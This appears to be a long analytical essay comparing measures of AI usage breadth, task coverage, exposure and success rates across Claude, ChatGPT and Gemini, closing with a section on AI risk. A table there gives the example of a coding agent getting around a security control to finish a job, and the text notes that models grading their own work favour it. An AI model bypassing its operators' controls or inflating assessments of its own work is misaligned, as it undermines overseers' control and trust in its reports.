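The last Claude figures come from the March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, based on a million conversations sampled from the app and the API between 5 and 12 February. The earlier ones come from the January 2026 report. The ChatGPT data accompany OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported the averages in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, on the news site PPC Land. Bick and colleagues calculated the Copilot share from Tomlinson and colleagues' study of 200,000 conversations.

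Rows with different task lists can't be compared, because a shorter list raises the top-ten share. When Bick and colleagues put Claude and ChatGPT data on the same list of 332 activities, the top-ten share was 46% for Claude and 53% for ChatGPT. That seven-point gap suggests that people use ChatGPT only somewhat more narrowly than Claude, while the gap of more than 30 points in the table makes the difference look much larger.

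### Whether use is broadening

Use of the Claude app narrowed slightly during 2025 before it broadened. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations fell from 40% of conversations in March to 34% in November, so growth in coding can't explain the narrowing. Educational tasks, including help with coursework, grew from 9% to 15% between January and November.

Anthropic gives several causes for the fall from 24% to 19% over the next three months. Coding moved from the app to the API. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. More casual users also signed up, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

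Anthropic's numbers support the changes in coursework and personal use better than the move of coding out of the app. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 34% of the app's conversations in November and 35% in February, so their share didn't shrink over those three months, although according to the March report it has fallen by 18% since August. Personal use rose as much as coursework fell, and work made up about 46% of conversations in both months.

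Nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample, so the app's use broadened because people spread their requests more evenly over familiar tasks. This shift would barely raise a cumulative count of tasks, but it would raise the effective number of tasks, which weights each task by its use.

The API's top-ten share rose by four points between August and November 2025 and by one more point by February. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up one in ten API records in November, compared with 6% of the app's conversations. Anthropic thinks a few high-value uses still produce outsized economic value even as its models get better at a wider range of tasks. This fits the way companies work, since a firm that has built software to answer billing questions may run it thousands of times a day, while a person at a chat window may want something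 different every hour. The true concentration is probably higher than 33%, because Claude Code splits one coding job into calls that count as several tasks.

In the October 2026 ChatGPT data, "making decisions and solving problems" was the largest category of US work requests in the first quarter of 2026, at 21.6%, followed by "thinking creatively" at 15.6%. Over the preceding year, requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of US work use. "Interacting with computers", which includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%, and Germany had a similar fall.

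Many of those programming requests may have gone to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the ChatGPT figures leave out. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI says that Codex is probably drawing technical work towards coding agents.

A move like this lowers the top-ten share even if nobody asks for anything new. Suppose the ten most common activities make up 56% of requests, and programming, one of the ten, makes up 12%. If half of the programming requests move to Codex, the ten activities account for 50 of every 94 remaining requests. The top-ten share would fall to 53%, a drop more than half as large as the one OpenAI observed.

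Copilot's use broadened too early for this explanation. The entropy of its use rose by about 0.5 bits over nine months in 2024, and OpenAI didn't release Codex until April 2025. So on Copilot, at least, people were spreading their requests over more activities before coding agents were in wide use.

The ChatGPT average also describes a shrinking share of the product's use. Work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests from individual accounts, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). The categories available for all requests are much broader. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that writing fell from 34% in July 2024 to 21%, practical advice now leads with 28.1%, and coding help is down to 4.6%. The largest category therefore makes up a smaller share of requests than it used to,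 but this is weak evidence of broader use because "practical advice" could cover a handful of tasks or thousands.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* page gives more detail on the work requests. It links to a download with each intermediate activity's monthly share of messages, which anyone can use to calculate ChatGPT's effective number of activities. The data exclude enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that they probably under-represent business and technical use.

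### New users or new habits

A product's use can broaden without any of its users changing what they ask for. Suppose an assistant's users are all programmers, and their ten most common tasks, all coding ones, each account for 5% of their requests. A group of parents then joins and sends the same number of requests, and their ten most common tasks, all household ones, also account for 5% each. Each of these 20 tasks now makes up 2.5% of all requests, so the share of the ten most common tasks falls from 50% to 25%.

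Something like this seems to have happened with Claude. In February 2026, 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. AI research and startup fundraising were among the tasks whose users were most experienced, while newer users asked for haikus, sports scores and party food ideas.

The two groups also seem to favour different tasks. The ten most common tasks within each group made up 20.7% of use among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% among everyone else, but the ten most common tasks across the whole app made up 19%. If both groups had the same top ten, the combined figure would lie between theirs.

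People over 35 send a growing share of ChatGPT messages in nearly every country, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. New kinds of user within countries could explain some of the fall in ChatGPT's average top-ten share. The arrival of new countries can't explain it, because OpenAI tracked the same 74 countries in every quarter.

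New features can also broaden use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, requests to make, analyse or find images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages worldwide, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. People seem to have found a use for the new ability within a few months. But improvements don't always broaden use. Claude's models improved during 2025, while companies' use of them through the API became more concentrated.

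### How broad one person's use is

To find out whether individuals broaden their use, researchers have to follow the same people over time. OpenAI did this with a random 0.1% of the ChatGPT accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. A classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories, which OpenAI calls capabilities. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many categories as in their first 28 days.

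The doubling is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count is cumulative. Suppose a person sends ten messages every 28 days, and each message has a 60% chance of being about email and a 4% chance of falling into each of ten other categories. The first ten messages will include an average of 4.4 categories. After six months, the person will have sent about 65 messages, which will include an average of 10.3 categories. The count more than doubles even though the person's habits haven't changed.

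People who send more messages reach their rarer categories sooner, so the 50% increase in messages would raise the count further. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of messages, such as each person's first 50 and the 50 they sent around the six-month mark. The six-month result also includes only people who signed up by the end of November 2025, because the data end on 31 May 2026.

Anthropic compared newer and more experienced users without relying on a cumulative count and found only a small difference, 22.2% against 20.7%. But the two groups were different people. Those who signed up early may always have had more varied work, and those who found Claude useless had probably left before Anthropic took its sample. Neither company has shown that the typical person's use becomes much broader with experience.

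### Work outside one's own occupation

People can also widen their range at work by taking on tasks that used to belong to other people's jobs. Chin and Richmond measured this with more than 800,000 work-related messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. They identified the users' roles from ChatGPT Business accounts and analysed messages from the same people's individual accounts. The users belonged to eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

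Chin and Richmond classified 61.5% of work-related messages as generic, meaning they involved activities that resemble the traditional work of most of the groups, such as writing emails. Another 21.8% concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks from another one. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% crossed an occupational boundary. That percentage has attracted the most attention, but it excludes more than six in ten work-related messages.

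The share of occupation-specific messages that crossed a boundary was 77% in customer experience, 75% in design and 69% in human resources. Some occupations take in many outside tasks while few outsiders take on theirs:

| Occupation | Share of its workers' messages that involve other occupations' tasks | Average share of other workers' messages that involve its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 35.2% | 1.7% |
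| Marketing | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| Engineering | 18.5% | 7.4% |

The tasks people take on from other fields are often ordinary. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in each of the seven groups outside finance. When people outside marketing did marketing work, a quarter of their messages were about promotional material such as flyers and social media posts.

These percentages depend on how Chin and Richmond drew the boundaries between occupations. They counted an activity as part of someone's occupation if O*NET links it to that occupation, or if its wording is close enough in meaning to one that O*NET links. The cut-off was a similarity score of 0.80, where 1 means identical. A stricter cut-off would move some messages from a person's own occupation to someone else's. The sample also excludes specialised messages that belong to none of the eight groups, such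 as a salesperson's questions about nursing, which makes the share of messages that cross a boundary look smaller.

A more basic problem is that O*NET describes what an occupation has usually involved, which may not be what a particular worker does. In a three-person company, the person in charge of marketing may always have done the accounts. According to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), Chin and Richmond caution that they can't tell whether AI is creating this kind of work or helping people with responsibilities they already had.

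In their data, among people who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9% of messages crossed a boundary in workspaces with two to five seats, compared with 16.3% in those with more than 100. People in small firms may turn to ChatGPT because they have no specialist to ask, or they may already have had broader jobs. The heaviest users showed no such steady pattern.

The crossover rate also doesn't measure the range of tasks a person uses ChatGPT for. A designer who sends half their messages about one task from another occupation, such as checking invoices, has a very high crossover rate but may be using ChatGPT for only two kinds of work. Another designer might use it for 30 design tasks and have a crossover rate of zero.

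Repeated use of AI for a task from another occupation is better evidence of a lasting change than a single attempt. Someone who once asks ChatGPT to explain a clause in a lease hasn't taken on legal work. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (September 2026) reported that tasks from other occupations can become a recurring part of how people use AI, and that some persist more than others. However, a task can recur in someone's messages without becoming part of their job.

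Hiring data show a similar trend. In *AI's effect on freelance work* (November 2026), OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork found that clients posting AI-related jobs were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. These clients were also offering larger budgets, which suggests that at least some of them want the broader range enough to pay for it. But people who mention AI in a job posting are probably keener on it than most employers, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

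### How much of work and life is covered

Google's ATLAS study gives the most detailed picture of coverage. Iscenko and colleagues counted an occupation as using Gemini if at least 50 people worldwide brought its tasks to the system during a two-week sample in April 2026. By that standard, 68% of occupations used it, and those occupations employ 88% of US workers. Coverage of individual tasks was much lower. About 20% of O*NET's tasks had at least 25 users, and in the median occupation with any such task, 21% of tasks did.

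| Share of an occupation's tasks with at least 25 Gemini users | Share of occupations | Share of US employment in those occupations |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | about 30% | 44–50% |
| At least half | 11% | 26–31% |
| At least three-quarters | 3% | 9–10% |

Software testers, human resources specialists and document management specialists are in the bottom row. A further 29% of occupations had no task with 25 users, including fast food cooks, refuse collectors and police patrol officers. Including them would bring the median below 21%.

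The occupations with the highest coverage employ a disproportionate number of people, perhaps partly because large occupations more easily pass the threshold of 25 users in a fortnight. An occupation with a million workers needs only a tiny fraction of them to bring a task to Gemini, while one with 2,000 workers might never reach the threshold.

Iscenko and colleagues interpret the median as showing that workers use AI for about a fifth of their occupation's tasks. The data don't quite show that, because they combine everyone's use, and each worker may use Gemini for only one of those tasks. The people asking may not even belong to the occupation. When a salesperson asks for help calculating financial data, a classifier that sees only the conversation may attribute the task to accountants. Chin and Richmond's results suggest that this happens often.

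Anthropic's estimates of coverage have grown over time. Handa and colleagues found that 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks in the Claude data of early 2025. By November, with all of Anthropic's samples combined, the figure had reached 49%, and the February 2026 sample barely changed it. Growth may have slowed because people have already tried Claude on most of the tasks they are likely to bring to it, or because the remaining tasks are too rare to appear in a sample of a million conversations.

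Coverage looks far more complete in private life, where over 86% of conversations with the Gemini app and Google's AI Mode take place. These conversations cover some 300 activities in the American Time Use Survey, which account for about 98% of Americans' waking time.

The 98% figure measures the range of subjects people bring up with Gemini, which is much wider than the range of tasks they hand over. An activity counts as covered if enough people ask about it, however little of it Gemini does. Requests for hiking routes, for example, count toward hiking, even though Gemini only suggests where to walk. The figure therefore doesn't mean that AI takes part in 98% of people's waking lives.

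The amount of time people spend on an activity strongly predicts how often they ask about it. But government services and civic duties come up almost 20 times as often as the time people spend on them would predict. Filling in a benefits form takes an hour or two a year, but many people don't know how to do it. Legal, financial and educational questions are also more common than time use would predict.

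### Broad but shallow

Iscenko and colleagues describe AI's use at work as broad but shallow. By shallow, they mean that people use it for a small part of each occupation's tasks. They also found that people rarely hand over a whole task. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, people tried to automate a task from end to end in fewer than 10% of conversations. In most, they asked for part of a draft, comments on existing work, ideas or information. Non-routine cognitive work makes up almost 65% of Gemini's work conversations but only about 35% of professional tasks in the economy.

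Whether use this shallow counts as general depends on what it means to cover an occupation. In the same data, Gemini covers about 71% of occupations if one task with 25 users is enough, but 3% if it takes three-quarters of an occupation's tasks.

Two systems might each cover 20% of all tasks, with people using the first for a fifth of the tasks in every occupation and the second for every task in a fifth of occupations. If use is spread evenly over those tasks, both systems have the same coverage, the same top-ten share and the same effective number of tasks. Only a measure that accounts for how similar the tasks are, such as Leinster and Cobbold's, would distinguish them. Tasks within an occupation tend to resemble each other, so the first system would score higher, and it is more general in the sense that it covers a wider variety of work. An employer who wants to automate a whole job would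 still prefer the second.

Gemini is much closer to the system that gets a little use almost everywhere. That supports the claim that people use it for an unusually wide variety of work, since a fifth of O*NET's list is still nearly 4,000 tasks. It neither supports nor refutes the claim that Gemini could take over most jobs, because ATLAS records what people bring to Gemini, and a task may be missing either because Gemini does it badly or because nobody has thought to ask.

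## Why ability and use come apart

In one fortnight, people brought Gemini nearly 4,000 of the tasks on O*NET's list, but this doesn't show that Gemini can do them all. There may also be tasks a model can do that nobody will give it any time soon.

People seldom state the assumptions they make when they infer use from ability, or ability from use. The first inference assumes that people know what a system can do and are free to use it. The second assumes that people stop giving a system tasks it fails at.

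### Theoretical and observed exposure

Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated O*NET's tasks in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

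Observed exposure, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, adds evidence from usage logs. It counts tasks that score above 0 and have had enough work-related use of Claude. A task gets full weight if people automate it and half weight if they work on it with Claude. For both scores, Anthropic then averages an occupation's tasks, weighted by how much working time each takes.

Suppose a property manager's job consists of three tasks:

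| Task | Share of working time | Theoretical score | Use of Claude | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to tenants | 50% | 1 | Common, as joint drafting | 0.5 |
| Reconciling rents in the firm's accounting software | 30% | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Inspecting flats | 20% | 0 | None | 0 |

The job's theoretical exposure is 50% × 1 + 30% × 0.5 = 65%, and its observed exposure is 50% × 0.5 = 25%.

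For computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. If people used Claude for every computing task but always collaborated with it, observed exposure would still be only 50%. The observed score also excludes use of ChatGPT, Gemini and every other system.

Some of the gap between ability and use is real, though. Authorising drug refills has a theoretical score of 1, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Legal limits, specialised software and the need for a person to check the result can keep a feasible task from appearing in the logs.

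The opposite mismatch looks rare, since only 3% of Claude use involves tasks that score 0. But this doesn't show that Claude does the other 97% well, because the scores are judgements about what the models of early 2023 could speed up. Many tasks that score 0 are also physical, such as pruning trees, so people couldn't give them to a chatbot.

The AI company Cohere (2026) objects that such scores describe specific systems at a specific moment and use only one list of occupations. Bick and colleagues cite research in which the same rating method gives notably different results with newer models. If newer models can do more of the tasks on the list, the gap between ability and use is wider than the 2023 scores suggest.

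### How well exposure predicts use

Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with the share of workers in each occupation who said they used AI for their jobs. Five of the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations, and the sixth, from 2018, explained less than 1%. Across tasks, three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score explained between 7% and 44% of the variation. In both comparisons, the version that assumed the least capable AI explained much less than the other two.

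Exposure is a poor predictor of any one person's AI use. A worker's occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in who uses AI. At the level of individual tasks, the task explains 11% of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others with the same tasks hardly use it.

The table compares actual use in several occupations with the rate they would have if they followed the average relationship between exposure and use.

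| Occupation | Workers who use AI | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49% | 21% |

Some of these gaps may be flukes. The analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a percentage based on 20 people can be wrong by about 20 points in either direction. The shortfall in clerical work is more convincing, because bank tellers, data entry keyers and insurance clerks also use AI much less than predicted.

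Bick and colleagues explain the gaps with a simple model, in which worker i uses AI for task t if the gain is at least as large as the cost of adopting it:

g_t ≥ μ_t + ξ_i + ε_it

g_t is the productivity gain. The cost has three parts. μ_t covers barriers that everyone doing the task faces, such as a rule against putting patients' records into a chatbot. ξ_i covers the worker's own barriers, such as lacking technical skill or a reason to work faster. ε_it covers whatever remains, such as when one person finds AI easy to use for code but awkward for brainstorming.

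Privacy rules and liability could explain why only 5% of workers who prescribe treatments use AI to do so, although exposure predicts 26%. Clerical workers may also have fewer technical skills and more standardised procedures. Teachers and repairers have more autonomy over how they work, so they can try AI wherever it seems useful. These explanations are plausible, but the survey couldn't test most of them.

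Bick and colleagues found that among people who use AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in their jobs. This may be because they are keener on AI, not because they have more experience with it. To reduce that problem, Bick and colleagues looked at workers whose *other* tasks are ones for which most people find AI useful. These workers were more likely to use AI for a given task. People seem to learn what AI can do on an easy case and then try it elsewhere, which would mean that many people who haven't had an easy case don't know what it can do.

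Others may know that AI can do a task but not want it to. Cohere cites a study that found a substantial group of tasks that AI could perform but workers don't want automated.

The survey also asks workers about their own use, but their employers may be the ones who decide whether to use AI. Customer service representatives rank second in Anthropic's list of occupations by observed exposure, because companies increasingly send such work through the API. Yet only 30% of the representatives themselves use AI. A company could have handed thousands of customer queries to Claude while its remaining staff answer the rest without it. An occupation's tasks may therefore be handed to AI even if few of its workers use it.

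### What workers think AI can do

Another way to look for unused ability is to ask workers. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. Across occupations, this reported exposure was generally higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

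The differences between the measures would produce that ordering even if people already gave AI everything it could do. Theoretical exposure includes tasks that AI can only speed up, so it should exceed the share AI can do alone. Observed exposure covers every task on an occupation's list, whereas respondents were thinking of the tasks they do themselves. Respondents were also unusually heavy users. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and the analysis excluded anyone with fewer than five Claude sessions.

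People who delegated more of their work also thought AI could do more of it. Anthropic suggests that handing over a whole task may show people what AI can finish, or that people who already believe in AI may be more willing to delegate. If the first explanation is right, cautious users underestimate AI because they never let it finish a whole task.

Workers with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than first-year workers did. Many respondents said AI lacked the judgement and knowledge of context their work requires. Experienced workers may notice errors that a beginner would miss, which fits Breunig's argument that experts' choices are better evidence of ability than novices' choices.

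### What an agent could take over

A model can speed up a task without being able to take it over. It might halve the time a radiologist spends on a report, for example, but the radiologist must still sign the report. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) therefore had two Claude models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks by how much of each an AI agent could carry out with the technology of October 2026. Partial delegation means the agent completes substantial steps alone, but a person must still do an essential step or correct the result. Full delegation means the person only assigns the task and accepts the finished work.

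An estimated 35.2% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% is fully delegable. The estimated share that is partly or fully delegable is 82% for managers, 78% for clerical workers, 70% for professionals and 12% for elementary occupations such as labouring. Very little of managers' work is fully delegable, because the models left decisions to people.

Although the index uses a stricter test than theoretical exposure, the two scores have a correlation of 0.93 across occupations. The index's correlation with observed Claude use is only 0.69. Receptionists, for example, have one of the largest shares of fully delegable tasks, yet hardly any American receptionists use AI.

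The ratings also show that 64% to 74% of office work, depending on the group, requires access to systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. Legal responsibility or the need for a licensed signature is an obstacle for 45% of professionals' work but only 11% of clerical work. An employer could remove many of these obstacles by giving the agent a password, without changing the model.

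The index's ranking of occupations is more trustworthy than its percentages. One of the two models put the world figure at 35% and the other at 51%. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño told the stricter model that it was a coding agent, the share of a 1,500-task sample that it rated at least partly delegable rose from 38% to 57%. A group of people led by one of the authors rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers and gave a higher figure than the models' combined rating, 46% compared with 37%.

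### Use without success

People also give AI many tasks that it fails to complete. The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* estimates that Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations in its app and 49% of API requests. Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks. In the API, its success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, passing 50% at about 3.5 hours. The rate fell more slowly in the app, perhaps because users can correct Claude as they go, and a straight line through the app data would not reach 50% until about 19 hours.

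People seem to keep using AI systems despite their failures. Software development is among the most common uses of Claude, but Claude's success rate on these tasks in the app was 61%, below average. Agarwal and colleagues found that creative, complex and non-routine tasks attracted the most use, although Claude succeeds slightly less often at complex tasks than at simple ones.

This is often perfectly sensible. Suppose that doing a task alone takes b minutes, and that asking the AI and checking its answer takes c minutes. If the AI succeeds with probability p, using it saves time on average whenever:

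p > c / b

A programmer who spends five minutes asking an AI to do a two-hour job and checking the result saves time on average if the AI succeeds more than 5/120 of the time, or about 4%. The programmer might therefore use AI for the job every day even if it failed nine times out of ten. When trying takes little time, it is wrong to assume that people abandon tasks at which a system fails.

### Why the success rates are weak evidence

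Claude judged whether Claude had succeeded, from the transcript alone. If a model wrongly takes a notice period to be 30 days, it may write 30 days into a lease and then approve the lease. Language models also tend to favour their own work, as Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño note about their raters.

Anthropic's researchers checked the method against a human researcher's judgments on a small set of app conversations. For the API, they used internal and invented data. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes the results as accurate in direction but not exact. Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person, so the success and task-length figures being compared came from the same model. The lower API figure has a further problem because each record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

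Because users choose the tasks, a model's success rate can mislead even if every result is judged perfectly. METR gives every model the same fixed set of tasks, but people with work to finish mostly avoid requests they expect to fail. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and four in five requests are easy. Its success rate is 78%. A new version succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so users start making half their requests hard. The measured rate drops to 72.5%, although the new model is better at both kinds of task. The old model would have scored 60% on the same mix.

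### Weighting coverage by success

Coverage treats a task as fully covered even if the system usually fails at it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* corrects for this with what it calls effective AI coverage:

effective coverage = Σ w_t · s_t

Here w_t is the share of a worker's time that task t takes, and s_t is Claude's success rate, or zero if the task doesn't appear in the data.

Data entry workers rise sharply by this measure. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, a coverage of 22%. But one of the two, reading and entering data from documents, takes most of their day, and Claude usually does it successfully. If it took 70% of their time and Claude succeeded in 80% of attempts, that task alone would give an effective coverage of 56%. Microbiologists fall because half of their tasks appear in the data, but not the one that takes the most time, hands-on research with laboratory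 equipment. Occupations with nearly complete coverage generally fall too.

The correction is only as reliable as the success rates it uses. Radiologists move up because Claude rates itself highly at interpreting diagnostic images and reporting on them. But some of those conversations may come from patients curious about their own scans, and explaining a scan to a patient's satisfaction is not the same as making a diagnosis. A hospital shouldn't treat that score as evidence that Claude can do a radiologist's work.

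### Benchmarks and everyday requests

The gap between ability and use can also look larger than it is because tests leave out much of what people ask for. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) identified the capabilities needed for each of the 100 most common tasks in early Claude data, tasks that made up about half of all use. They then looked for a widely used benchmark for each capability.

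| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Suitable benchmark in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | No |
| Generating content | 25.5% | Yes |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Yes |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can need several capabilities. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* gives checking a report for tone as an example of reviewing, and converting a list of references to another style as an example of structuring data.

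The gap in testing is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Miller and Tang count correcting software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, so coding benchmarks test part of the 58.9%. Evaluators have also begun to use finished pieces of work from real occupations. Heavy use of an untested capability does not mean that models lack it, since a model may be excellent at checking the tone of a report even if no benchmark measures this.

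### When breadth of use is good evidence

Use is better evidence of ability when c / b is high, because people gain from an attempt only if p > c / b. Suppose a lawyer could draft a contract in two hours, and asking an AI for a draft and checking it properly takes 90 minutes. The lawyer gains only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. A lawyer who is still doing this after six months has probably found that it does. The programmer who spends five minutes on each attempt has shown only that the success rate exceeds 4%.

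Broad use is good evidence of broad ability when people can recognise failures, suffer real consequences from them and still bring the same kinds of task. It is poor evidence when requests are free and users can't judge the answers. For example, a tenant who never discovers that legal advice was wrong has no reason to stop asking for it. Providers could strengthen the evidence by calculating breadth twice, once from all tasks and once from only those that people with relevant expertise continue to bring after several months.

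Narrow use is evidence about a model's ability only if people had a reason to try it on more tasks. If experienced programmers with unrestricted access tried a model on database design and went back to doing it themselves, the model is probably bad at it or too slow to be worth using. But when the software company's engineers give their model only ten kinds of task, that isn't evidence about whether it can draft a contract, because drafting contracts isn't their job.

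## Which measure tracks the risk of harm

A regulator with enough staff to examine only one model has to choose between the engineers' very capable model and the broadly used office assistant. The right choice depends on which harm the regulator most wants to prevent. AI systems can contribute to harm in at least five ways.

| Kind of harm | Example | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A thief uses a model to break into a company's network | A more able model, and more people with access to it |
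| Errors in delegated work | An assistant puts the wrong notice period in a lease, and the landlord signs it | More uses, harder tasks and less checking |
| Harm to users who rely on a system | A patient stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice | Trust in the system, and having nobody else to ask |
| Dependence across society | Hospitals can't schedule operations when one provider goes offline | More organisations giving more tasks to the same system |
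| A system acting against its operators' intentions | A coding agent gets around a security control to finish a job | Ability, access and a tendency to act this way |

A more capable model is more useful to a thief but usually less likely to make an error in a lease. Dependence on a system can do harm even if the system never makes a mistake. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, its users could switch to other models. But hospitals that had handed all their scheduling to one system would struggle if it went offline and their staff no longer knew how to do the work.

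### A simple model of expected harm

For harms that arise one use at a time, a short formula separates the causes:

expected harm = Σ n_t · f_t · s_t · (1 − c_t)

Here n_t is the number of times people use the system for task t, f_t is the share of those uses that fail, s_t is the severity of an uncaught failure, and c_t is the chance that somebody catches a failure in time. The unit of severity is arbitrary and could be an hour spent fixing a mistake.

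Suppose an office gives an assistant 100 routine tasks, 1,000 times each. The assistant fails 1% of the time, each failure has a severity of 1, and staff catch 90% of the failures. A clinic gives the same assistant a single task, calculating drug doses, 1,000 times. The failure rate is again 1%, but each failure has a severity of 1,000 and nobody checks the doses.

| | Uses | Failures | Failures nobody catches | Severity of each | Expected harm |
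|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 office tasks | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| One dosing task | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The dosing task causes 100 times as much expected harm as all the office tasks together. If one usage log covered both workplaces, the effective number of tasks would be 101. Removing the dosing task would reduce that number by 1% and the expected harm by 99%. So breadth of use is almost useless as a guide to risk in this example. A general ability score is no better, because the office and the clinic use the same model.

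The four factors need different kinds of evidence. Usage logs give the number of uses. Tests can estimate the failure rate if the test tasks resemble the real ones. Severity depends on what people do with the result, and the chance of catching a failure depends on who checks the result. Testers and providers usually cannot see either of these.

A better model doesn't necessarily do less harm, because people may check its work less. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and users catch 90% of its failures, so 1% of uses end in an uncaught failure. A new version fails only 2% of the time, but users trust it more and catch only 40% of its failures. Uncaught failures then rise to 1.2% of uses.

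The failure rate f_t also has to be defined differently for some harms. In deliberate misuse, a failure is a harmful request that succeeds, so f_t rises with ability. When a system acts against its operators' intentions, f_t is the probability that it attempts something it shouldn't, multiplied by the probability that the attempt works. Tests of ability estimate only the second probability.

### Where breadth still matters

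Breadth matters more when it brings in tasks that nobody has tested. Suppose a developer tests the 500 most common tasks, but users bring 3,000, and each of the 2,500 untested tasks has only ten uses a year. If five of the untested tasks are dangerous, with a severity of 10,000, a failure rate of 10% and nobody to catch the failures, they add 5 × 10 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 50,000 to the expected harm. Those 50 uses add five times as much harm as the clinic's dosing task. In this case, the plain count of tasks is the measure of breadth to use.

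A single flaw can also affect many tasks at once. For example, foreign attackers broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 and compromised the American institutions they were after. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the break-in may also have endangered all of Microsoft's other customers. The company's services are so closely connected that an attacker could reach a customer who used only some of them.

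The formula can miss this danger because it adds up averages. Suppose people use an assistant 100,000 times a year and 1% of uses fail independently of one another. That makes about 1,000 failures, and staff who can repair 5,000 a year can handle them. Now suppose the assistant normally works perfectly, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every use fail. The expected number of failures is still 1,000 a year, but in a year with a faulty update, the staff would leave 95,000 failures unrepaired.

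Breadth makes such a year worse. If all 100,000 failures were in the same kind of letter, one correction might fix them all. If they were spread over 300 tasks, the repairs would need accountants, lawyers and nurses, and each group would first have to discover that something was wrong.

### The case for measuring ability

The argument for judging risk by what a system can do has three premises and a conclusion:

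1. The worst harms need very few uses.
2. A system can't do in use what it is unable to do.
3. Developers and governments can test ability before release.
4. So a regulator who wants to prevent the worst harms should measure ability.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Using a model once to shut down a power grid does more harm than millions of badly written emails. In the formula, one successful use with a severity of a million outweighs the office's 100 tasks by 10,000 to 1, yet a sample of usage logs would probably not include it.

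OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, its Preparedness Framework, reflects this reasoning. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on how many people use the model or what they use it for.

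But neither condition is about generality either. Both concern one dangerous field, so the argument supports testing for particular abilities more than measuring the range of abilities. The two are connected, since breaking into a well-defended network takes planning, programming and persistence, and a model weak in any of them may fail. A general model can also acquire a dangerous skill that nobody set out to give it. Even so, a regulator would learn far more from one good test of hacking than from a total score over ten domains of cognition.

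The second premise holds for misuse but not for errors. A thief can use a model only for tasks it can do, but ordinary users can ask it for anything. Anthropic estimates that Claude fails in about a third of conversations in its app. Harm from errors comes from the tasks a system does badly, which a list of its abilities leaves out.

Events in August 2026 support the third premise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how early evidence of critical cyber abilities in the company's Astra model led it to require researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Astra had no public users at the time, so records of public use could not have provided this evidence.

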